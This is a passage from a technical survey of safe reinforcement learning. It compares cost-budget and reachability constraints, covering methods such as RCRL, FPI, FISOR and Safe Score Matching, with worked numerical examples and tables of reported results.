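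Mestres and colleagues' theory also covers the training period. If the first policy is safe, later policies stay close to the cost limit with high probability, whereas RCRL's safety guarantee applies only after convergence. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the theory's conditions on step sizes and the number of simulated runs.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

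Yu and colleagues point out that a reachability constraint can express a budget if the state includes the amount left to spend. Call this amount z. It starts at the full budget d and changes at each step according to

z′ = (z − c(s)) / γ

where c(s) is the cost of the current state. Dividing by γ expresses the remainder in the next step's terms, so the same rule applies at every time. Setting h(s, z) = −z gives a constraint that holds while z is at least zero. Once z is negative it stays negative, because costs cannot refill it. V_h(s, z) ≤ 0 is therefore equivalent to a total discounted cost of at most d.

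Suppose that γ = 0.9, the budget is 2 and each unsafe step costs 1. Two unsafe steps in a row reduce the remaining budget z from 2 to 1.11 and then to 0.12. A third would bring it to −0.97 and break the constraint. If the agent instead stays safe for the next 20 steps, z grows to 1.02, which is enough for another violation. An undiscounted budget would not grow during safe steps.

The new constraint is stricter than the original budget because it applies to each run separately. With a budget of 1, it rules out the policy whose cost is 100 from ten starts, even though the average cost is 1. To express the original average in this form, Wachi and colleagues compare the expected cost at each step with the expected remaining budget. The agent can't observe that average during a single run.

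Adding z to the state can also make infeasible states feasible. The cart at position 3 with speed 2 cannot avoid leaving the track, but it can return after about 57 unsafe steps. This state becomes feasible with an undiscounted budget of 60 unsafe steps, provided the cart drives back promptly.

Yu and colleagues did not test the idea, but Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, built a method on the same extra variable. Whenever z is negative, they replace the task's usual cost with a large penalty n, which approximates the infinite penalty that corresponds to the exact constraint. They then train an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Because the policy observes z, training from many initial budgets produces one policy that works for all of them. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) adjusts the initial budget automatically during training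 to reduce violations.

On a grid with 100 points per variable, adding z increases the cart's 10,000 points to a million. A neural network handles the extra variable more easily, but it has to learn how the best action changes with z. Discounting also makes an unspent budget grow without limit. If costs are at most 1, an implementation can cap z at 1/(1 − γ), because that budget already covers a violation at every future step.

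In continuous time, a budget can also make the value function discontinuous. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Framework with Soft Constraints for Safety-Critical Systems* (Mballo, Lee and Tomlin, 2025) uses a budget variable that counts the time spent in violation. The counter runs only outside the permitted region, so its rate jumps at the boundary. This jump causes the discontinuity, so the paper approximates the value function with a family of smoother ones. It also proves that a budget of zero gives the classical reachability problem.

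### Why budget problems have better theory

For a budget, both return and cost are linear in how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. The discounted visit frequency is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

and the expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a)r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ. The expected cost has the same form, with c in place of r. With continuous states and actions, the sums become integrals.

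Any weighted average of two policies' visit frequencies is also the visit frequency of some policy. If one policy has a return of 6 and a cost of 0, and another has a return of 10 and a cost of 3, then every weighted average of these two results is achieved by some policy. With a budget of 1, choosing the second policy one time in three gives a return of 7.33. More generally, the best return is a concave function of the budget, so each extra unit of budget adds no more return than the one before.

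The duality gap is zero when the curve of best return against cost budget is concave. For a fixed λ, maximising return minus λ(cost − η) gives the height, at the budget η, of the line of slope λ that touches this curve from above. If the curve is concave, one of these lines touches it at η, so the best multiplier gives the best return. In the example, λ = 4/3 gives 7.33. If the curve had a dent at η, every such line would pass above it there, and the duality gap would be the distance from the curve to the lowest line.

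*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this result for bounded rewards when some policy meets every constraint with a margin. It also shows that a neural network policy adds only a small gap if it can closely imitate any policy. With rewards and costs of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and an imitation error of 0.01, the bound on this gap is about 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier for a slightly stricter budget. The largest possible return is 100, so the bound is informative for λ = 4/3 but useless for λ = 100.

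In practice, the network often outputs only the mean and variance of a single distribution. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that such a policy cannot imitate every other policy. For example, it may be unable to alternate randomly between a fast and a slow action without often choosing speeds in between.

The zero duality gap also depends on having a single known or simulated set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is positive when the policy must allow for a range of possible transition probabilities, and vanishes when the range shrinks to a single value.

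V_h is not linear in visit frequencies. Suppose a robot has to cross a room twice, and each time it can take a safe path or a shorter one through a forbidden strip. It can use coin flips to decide in three ways:

| Rule for the two crossings | Expected number of violations | Chance of any violation |
|---|---|---|
| Flip once and take the same path twice | 1 | 50% |
| Flip again before the second crossing | 1 | 75% |
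| Flip once and take the other path the second time | 1 | 100% |

Under each rule, half of all crossings go through the forbidden strip, so any cost that depends only on visit frequencies is the same for all three. If h is 1 in the strip and −1 elsewhere, the expected worst value of h for the three rules is 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. The worst value depends on how violations are grouped into runs, which cannot be determined from visit frequencies.

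The requirement never to violate the constraint is linear, since it means that the policy's visit frequency in unsafe states is zero. This is the zero-budget problem again. No policy can satisfy its constraint with a margin, so Paternain and colleagues' theorem does not apply. With finitely many states and actions, the problem is a finite linear program, which has no duality gap even without a margin. With continuous actions, there may be no finite multiplier that is large enough, as in the earlier example with return u and cost u².

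Mixing policies to close the gap is reasonable if the cost is fuel, but not if it is a collision.

### Setting the budget and the multiplier

A zero duality gap means that a good multiplier exists, but training still has to find it. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) studied how hard this is in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, using 2,480 training runs on eight simulated robot tasks. They trained policies with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 and plotted returns against costs. The best multiplier differed greatly between tasks and between cost limits in the same task.

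The plots also show how much a given limit restricts the policy. When a robot had to circle within a boundary, cutting the allowed cost reduced return sharply below a cost of about 20 but had little effect above it. For a hopping robot, return rose steeply at low costs, more slowly between about 25 and 300, and then steeply again. In theory, the best possible returns cannot follow this pattern of slowing and then steepening. Choosing at random between policies with costs on either side of 300 would earn more than the trained policies near 300, so training had probably not found the best policies there.

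Spoor and colleagues then compared three ways of setting the multiplier: a fixed value chosen from the earlier runs, the usual gradient update and a PID update. A PID update, borrowed from industrial control, can respond to the current violation and to how fast the cost is rising, as well as to accumulated violations. No method was consistently best. In one navigation task, all three exceeded the cost limit of 25, with average costs of 25.5, 25.5 and 30.8.

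Costs can also vary widely between training runs even when their average is within the limit. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier gave a mean cost of 284 over ten runs, but the standard deviation was 428, so some runs must have been far above the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether users should train with a stricter limit than they need. They also recommend testing methods at several limits, such as 5 and 400 for HalfCheetah.

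Sampling adds noise to the multiplier's update. In the example with ten dangerous starts in 1,000, a batch of 100 random starts has a 37% chance of including none of them. The estimated cost is then zero and λ falls, although the true average equals the budget.

Better update rules can reduce these problems. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a control technique designed to reject disturbances, and report up to 74% fewer violations and 67% lower average costs. A single multiplier is also much simpler to adjust and inspect than a network that outputs one for every state.

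### Which constraints suit a budget

Budgets are better when harm adds up. Mballo and colleagues give the example of a battery with limits on its temperature and charge. Exceeding them briefly to meet an urgent demand for power shortens the battery's life but does not destroy it. Limits on a helicopter engine's torque and on passengers' discomfort are similar. Under V_h, an hour slightly above a temperature limit would count as less serious than one second a little further above it, although the hour may cause much more wear. Energy use matters as a total rather than at its worst moment, so a budget is the natural way to limit it.

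Avoiding a collision on 99 trips does not compensate for causing one on the next. Sootla and colleagues make the same point about landing a plane, where a 99% success rate may not be enough. The reachability constraint directly matches the requirement that no collision occur.

Cost budgets are better suited to random transitions. An expected cost satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation whether or not transitions are random, so the standard algorithms need no changes. If every state carries some risk, RCRL stops optimising reward, while a problem with a positive budget may still have a useful solution. One alternative is to guard against the worst possible disturbance, but Ganai and colleagues note in their survey that this can make a controller too conservative. If the requirement is a maximum chance of collision, a budget on unsafe steps can enforce it, though with some extra caution. RESPO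 estimates that chance more directly, although discounting affects the estimate.

A budget also lets the designer accept a known amount of risk in exchange for performance. Wachi and colleagues observe that constraints that must hold with certainty usually lower the reward. A warehouse robot that occasionally brushes against soft packaging may be more useful than one that moves slowly enough never to touch it. But the designer has to choose the budget, which Ganai and colleagues say often takes a lot of tuning and prior knowledge of the environment.

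Many systems need both kinds of constraint. Mballo and colleagues compute the states from which an aircraft can reach its target without breaking a hard constraint or breaking a soft one for longer than a chosen time. They apply this to the emergency descent of an aircraft that has lost propulsion in wind. If the two constraints conflict, treating both as hard could leave no acceptable starting states, but a time budget for the less important one can keep a safe descent possible.

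## Reachability constraints enforced without a multiplier network

A multiplier network has to learn how much weight safety needs at each state, and it learns slowly so that the policy can adapt first. RESPO replaces the network with an estimated probability of violation and a single multiplier. Several other methods use the learned safety function directly to classify each state as feasible or infeasible. At states classified as feasible, the policy may pursue reward with any action that leads to another feasible state, while at other states it only tries to reduce the violation.

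In the earlier example with a fast, unsafe action and a slow, safe one, training with a multiplier kept switching between the two. A rule that forbids actions with a positive safety value selects the slow action immediately, however high the return from the fast one. But the rule works only if the safety function is right, and the methods differ mainly in how they learn that function.

### Separate updates inside and outside the feasible set

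Policy iteration, a classic algorithm for reinforcement learning without constraints, alternates between evaluating the current policy and improving it at every state. *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) adds a step that identifies the current policy's feasible set.

Their algorithm, FPI, represents this set with a feasibility function F. The function must be at most zero exactly where the policy stays safe, and it must be the fixed point of a contraction. RCRL's discounted safety value fails the first requirement, because it can be negative at a state that leads to a violation. The cost value function V_c meets both requirements. So does the constraint decay function,

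F(s) = γᴺ

where N is the number of steps until the first violation, and F(s) = 0 if there is none. In a deterministic environment, this is the same quantity as RESPO's discounted estimate p(s).

FPI then improves the policy with two rules:

- Outside the current feasible set, choose the action that minimises F at the next state.
- Inside it, choose the action with the highest r + γV(s′) among those that lead to another state in the set.

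The feasible set can't shrink, because the second rule keeps every state in the set from leaving it. A state outside the set joins it if one action leads into the set, since F is then zero at the next state. Yang and colleagues prove that the largest error in F shrinks to at most γ times its previous value in each round.

For the constraint decay function, the best possible F is zero at a feasible state and the initial error is at most 1, so this bound gives γᴺ ≤ γᵏ after k rounds. Any violation that the policy still commits from a feasible state is therefore at least k steps away. With n safe states, a run that lasts more than n steps without a violation has visited some state twice and will repeat itself forever, so after n + 1 rounds the policy's feasible set must be S_f.

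The return converges at the same rate, but it is guaranteed only to match or exceed the best return possible without leaving the first policy's feasible set. If that set is empty, the bound is uninformative, but it can be applied again from any later round. The proofs assume exact calculations, deterministic transitions, and finitely many states and actions. They do not require a saddle point or a finite optimal multiplier.

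### The neural version of FPI

For continuous tasks, Yang and colleagues combine FPI with soft actor-critic. A network G(s, a) estimates F at the next state, and an action counts as feasible when G is below 0.1. With γ = 0.99, an action that is certain to lead to a violation still counts as feasible if the violation is at least 230 steps away.

Inside the estimated feasible set, the policy's loss includes the barrier term −(1/t) log(0.1 − G), which grows without limit as G approaches the threshold. Its derivative gives G a weight of

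1 / (t(0.1 − G))

relative to reward. This acts like a multiplier, but the algorithm calculates it from the current safety estimate instead of learning it from past violations. With t = 1, the weight is 10 at G = 0, 100 at G = 0.09 and 1,000 at G = 0.099. Training multiplies t by 1.1 every 10,000 updates, so the weights fall tenfold after about 250,000 updates and only actions near the threshold remain strongly penalised.

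Yang and colleagues tested the trained policies from a grid of feasible starting states in four control tasks, with three training runs per method. The table gives the percentage of test episodes with a constraint violation. The baseline CPO uses a linear approximation of the cost constraint at each policy update.

| Task | FPI | SAC-Lag | SAC with barrier | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
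| Following a car | 0 | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Keeping in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 8.7 |
| Pendulum | 0 | 0 | 8.7 | 0 | 2.9 |
| Drone following a circle | 0 | 8.9 | 31.1 | 0 | 100 |

FPI's returns were also close to those of a model predictive controller with a long planning horizon. On a scale where that controller scores 0 and a random policy −1, FPI scored between −0.25 and −0.01.

The percentages are consistent with grids of only 15 to 24 starting states per task, and grids that small could easily miss a small unsafe region. SAC-Lag, which uses a single multiplier, also had no violations in three of the four tasks. None of the baselines used a multiplier network, so the results do not show that FPI is safer than RCRL.

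In plots, the learned feasible sets grew towards the largest feasible set during training. Yang and colleagues report the same pattern in their 2024 tutorial, where the set was small after 10 iterations and close to the largest one after 10,000.

### Reaching a goal and staying safe afterwards

A policy can stay in S_f forever without completing its task. *Feasible Reachable Policy Iteration* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore restricts FPI's search to states from which the policy can safely reach a goal. It uses a function that equals γⁿ if the policy reaches the goal at step n before any violation, −γⁿ if it violates a constraint at step n before reaching the goal, and zero if it does neither. The policy maximises return where this function is positive and maximises the function elsewhere. In the paper's tests, the method performed similarly to or better than the baselines with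 less experience.

The function ignores anything that happens after the goal is reached. Suppose the cart's goal is to pass position 4.5. A cart that arrives at position 4.6 with speed 1 has succeeded, but even full braking can't stop it before position 5.6.

Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, cover this case with what they call the reach-always-avoid problem. In the notation used here, the policy maximises

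min{max over t of r(s_t), −V_h(s)}

where r is now a score that is positive only at the goal. The first term is the best score at any time, and the second is the smallest safety margin over the whole run. Their minimum is positive only if the policy reaches the goal and never violates the constraint. No multiplier is necessary because a high score can't compensate for a violation.

Sharpless and colleagues prove that this problem splits into two simpler ones. The first is to find V_h^min, the best achievable safety value. The second is to reach a goal without an earlier violation, using the modified score

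r̃(s) = min{r(s), −V_h^min(s)}

Reaching the goal now counts only if the system can stay safe afterward. With r = x − 4.5, the cart at position 4.6 and speed 1 has r = 0.1 but r̃ = −0.6, so it does not succeed. At speed 0.6 it can stop at 4.96, so r̃ = 0.04 and it succeeds.

A related problem, in which the system must reach two goals in either order, splits into three problems with one goal each. In both this problem and the previous one, the best action can depend on the past. For example, a robot at a junction between two goals needs to know which one it has already visited. Sharpless and colleagues add two variables to the state, which record the best or worst value so far for each objective. They prove that using more of the history cannot improve the result.

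Their algorithm, DOHJ-PPO, learns the simpler problems and the combined one at the same time. They report that it was more successful, safer and faster than Lagrangian and earlier reachability methods in continuous control tasks, with little or no tuning. But it does not solve RCRL's problem, because it replaces the sum of rewards with the best score at a single moment. Tasks that require a drone to track a circle accurately throughout its flight, or to use little fuel, still need a sum of rewards.

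### Learning from recorded data

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses RCRL's two-case problem in settings where the agent can't experiment and learns only from a fixed set of recorded steps, some from safe runs and some from unsafe ones. The policy also has to stay close to the recorded behaviour, because the critics' estimates are unreliable for actions missing from the data.

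Zheng and colleagues attribute severe instability in RCRL to the joint training of its critics and policy. Their method, FISOR, separates three tasks, which are learning V_h^min, learning the value of reward, and fitting a policy using both. The first two do not involve the policy, so errors in the policy can't feed back into them.

To learn V_h^min, an algorithm has to take a minimum over actions, which could select an untested action with a falsely low estimate. FISOR instead fits V_h(s) to the estimates Q_h(s, a) of recorded actions using the loss

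|τ − 1(u > 0)|u², where u = Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s)

With τ = 0.9, an action safer than the current estimate counts nine times as much as a more dangerous one. If half the recorded actions at a state have Q_h = −1 and half have Q_h = 1, the fitted value is −0.8, close to the minimum of −1.

The method can misclassify a state as infeasible when safe actions are rare in the data. If only 10% of the recorded actions have Q_h = −1, the fitted value is 0, and at 5% it is 0.36. This error is on the cautious side, whereas discounting makes infeasible states look feasible.

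FISOR's policy reweights the recorded behaviour. At a feasible state, actions with Q_h ≤ 0 get weight exp(α₁A_r), where A_r is the action's reward advantage and α₁ sets how strongly the policy favours reward. All other actions there get zero weight. At an infeasible state, the weight is exp(−α₂A_h), which favours actions with a smaller worst violation.

Suppose at a feasible state the recorded drivers brake 50% of the time, coast 30% and accelerate 20%. The reward advantages are −1, 0 and 1, only accelerating is unsafe, and α₁ = 1. The new policy brakes 38% of the time, coasts 62% and never accelerates, however large the reward for accelerating.

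Separating reward from safety can lower the return of FISOR's policy, because FISOR computes reward values as if later actions could be unsafe. Suppose a robot can go left for a safe return of 5, or right to a state where a risky action gives 20 and a safe one gives 1. The value of going right is based on the 20, so the policy goes right. It must then take the safe action and ends up with 1. FPI and RCRL avoid this error because they evaluate reward under the current policy, including its later safe choices.

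Zheng and colleagues compared FISOR with six other methods on 26 simulated tasks, with three training runs each. Only FISOR kept the average cost below the benchmark's limit in every task. The limit was 10 in one group of tasks and 5 in the others, so the benchmark allowed some violations, although FISOR aims for none. FISOR's cost rounded to zero in seven tasks and reached 89% of the limit in one pushing task.

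In an ablation where FISOR no longer learned to reduce violations at infeasible states, its cost rose from 26% to 461% of the limit in one button-pressing task. Using V_c instead of V_h to identify the feasible set usually made the policy far too cautious. In a driving task, for example, it cut the normalised reward from 0.73 to −0.33. Estimates of V_c are rarely exactly zero, so small errors can make many feasible states look infeasible.

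### Choosing between separate safe actions

The set of safe actions may have gaps. If an obstacle is straight ahead, a drone can pass it on either side but can't keep flying straight. A Gaussian policy, which spreads its actions around a single average, may put that average in the gap. FISOR instead uses a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into an action over several steps. Such a policy can learn to go left or right without learning to go straight.

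*Safe Score Matching* trains a diffusion policy while the agent interacts with a simulator. Its method, SSM, builds on an earlier technique that trains each denoising step to move the action in the direction that raises the reward critic's estimate. SSM chooses the direction according to the safety critic:

| State | Action | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| V_h ≤ 0 | Q_h ≤ 0 | Raise the expected return |
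| V_h > 0 | Any | Lower the worst violation |

In the theory, the direction is zero for an unsafe action at a feasible state, because the ideal policy never takes such an action. The implementation applies its own correction in this case.

This rule follows from two theorems. If the critics are fixed and the objective includes a bonus for randomness, one distribution over actions is optimal at each state, and the directions in the table follow its gradient. The theorems do not cover training in which the critics keep changing.

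A third result is that if the safety critic's estimates are always within ε of the true values, SSM can misclassify an infeasible state as feasible only when the true V_h^min is between 0 and ε. Requiring estimates of at most −ε would prevent this misclassification. The experiments kept the threshold at zero, and there is no general method for finding ε.

The discount also contributes to ε. In the earlier example with a margin of 1 before a violation of 1, the discounted value 100 steps before the violation is −0.27 at γ = 0.99, while the true value is 1. The error is 1.27, and a threshold of −1.27 would reject every state there because h is never below −1.

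SSM had the best tracking or stabilisation results on three flight tasks by the main measure for each. On the HalfCheetah speed-limit task, where two of RCRL's five runs failed, SSM averaged 0.0 violations per episode with a reward of 2,754. On one of the flight tasks, it also needed only a sixth to a quarter as many simulated steps as RCRL and RESPO.

Part of this advantage may come from the diffusion policy. In a separate test with an ordinary cost budget, a diffusion policy earned more reward at a lower cost than a Gaussian one. *Safe Score Matching* does not report results for RCRL's multiplier network with a diffusion policy, which would separate the effect of the policy from that of the constraint method.

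### A reachability cost under a budget

A designer can also keep the cost budget and make the cost reflect future danger. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a car that has to swerve around an obstacle on a slippery road. Its constraint function combines the distance to the obstacle with a measure of the car's stability, because a swerve that avoids the obstacle can still make the car spin. The function smoothly approximates the larger of the two values and never falls below it, which makes the constraint slightly more cautious.

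They learn V_h^min from recordings of extreme driving in a real vehicle, with the same loss as FISOR. They then convert it into a cost for training in simulation:

c(s) = V_h^min(s)/ε_V, limited to the range from 0 to 1

where ε_V is the safety value at which the cost reaches its maximum. The expected discounted cost must stay within a budget, and a PID update adjusts a single multiplier. The method is therefore a hybrid, with a reachability function inside an ordinary CMDP.

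The cost starts when the car enters a state from which it can't stay safe, so the policy gets an earlier signal than it would from a cost for collisions alone. But the budget allows some violations. Suppose the car leaves the feasible set at the start of a run, incurs the full cost of 1 per step and crashes 20 steps later. With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost is 18.2, so a budget of 1 permits this in about one run in 18.

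The definition of the safe set also assumes the worst possible disturbance at every step, while the training target uses only the next state in the recording. The learned function therefore reflects the disturbances in the data, which may be milder than the worst case. Jiang and colleagues report that the vehicle reached its destination more often with their method than with the baselines, with smoother manoeuvres and larger safety margins, in simulation and in a real vehicle.

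Yu and several co-authors had already extended RCRL to uncertain dynamics in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate* (2022). The agent learns a model of the environment that predicts a range of possible next states, and the safety critic outputs a Gaussian distribution instead of a single value. The constraint applies to a quantile of that distribution. With a 95% quantile, for example, a mean of −0.2 satisfies the constraint if the standard deviation is 0.1 (quantile −0.04) but not if it is 0.2 (quantile 0.13). As the model improves, the distribution narrows and the constraint becomes less conservative.

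The method also trains a separate shield policy for safety. It changes what the constraint measures but does not abandon multipliers altogether. In their paper on FPI, Yang and colleagues group it with methods that turn a constrained problem into a series of unconstrained ones, mostly using Lagrange multipliers.

### Gains and losses against a multiplier network

The table compares what each method trains besides its policy. It omits the slowly updated critic copies that many algorithms keep.

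| Method | What enforces safety | Other learned functions | Source of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCRL | Multiplier for each state | Reward critic, safety critic, multiplier network | Simulator |
| FPI | Barrier term inside the feasible set | Two reward critics, feasibility function | Simulator |
| FISOR | Zero weight on unsafe actions | Two reward functions, two safety functions | Fixed data |
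| SSM | Switch between two directions | Reward and safety critics | Simulator |
| DOHJ-PPO | Minimum of score and safety margin | Values for the combined and simpler problems | Simulator |
| Collision-avoidance hybrid | Budget with one multiplier | Two reward critics, cost critic, two safety functions | Recordings, then simulator |

Methods without a multiplier network avoid training the network that has to learn most slowly, although they do not always use fewer networks overall. The policy no longer overshoots while a multiplier is still adjusting, and there is no cap λ_max to choose. ALaM keeps the multiplier network and damps its oscillation, but still has to coordinate its training with the policy's.

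The switch can also cause instability. If a safety estimate moves from −0.01 to 0.01, SSM stops pursuing reward at that state, whereas a multiplier would change only slightly. A mistaken negative estimate removes the safety term just as suddenly. RCRL's multiplier would also fall, since it uses the same kind of estimate, but only over many updates. FPI's barrier gives a smoother transition inside the feasible set.

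There is little direct evidence on stability. Of FPI, FISOR and SSM, only SSM has published results against RCRL. The other two showed less oscillation or fewer violations than methods that use a single multiplier rather than a multiplier network.

At infeasible states, these methods can reduce violations without an ever-growing multiplier, but whether they encourage a return to safety depends on the safety function. FISOR and SSM minimise the worst violation, so in theory they, like RCRL, give the agent no incentive to return, although the agent did leave the infeasible region in one of Zheng and colleagues' navigation examples. FPI's constraint decay function equals 1 at every unsafe state, so it gives no guidance to a system that needs more than one step to return. Replacing it with V_c would provide that guidance.

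FISOR causes no violations during training because it never acts, so it suits systems that are dangerous to experiment with. But it needs recordings of both safe and unsafe behaviour, and Zheng and colleagues warn that too little data can hurt performance. FPI and SSM can collect the experience they lack, but they violate the constraint while learning. The uncertainty-aware certificate needs a learned model, but it accounts for the model's errors.

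Most of these alternatives also keep RCRL's assumption of deterministic transitions. Ganai and colleagues' 2024 survey lists three model-free methods for safe reinforcement learning, and only RESPO handles stochastic dynamics. *Safe Score Matching* proposes probabilistic and worst-case versions of its safety value as future work.
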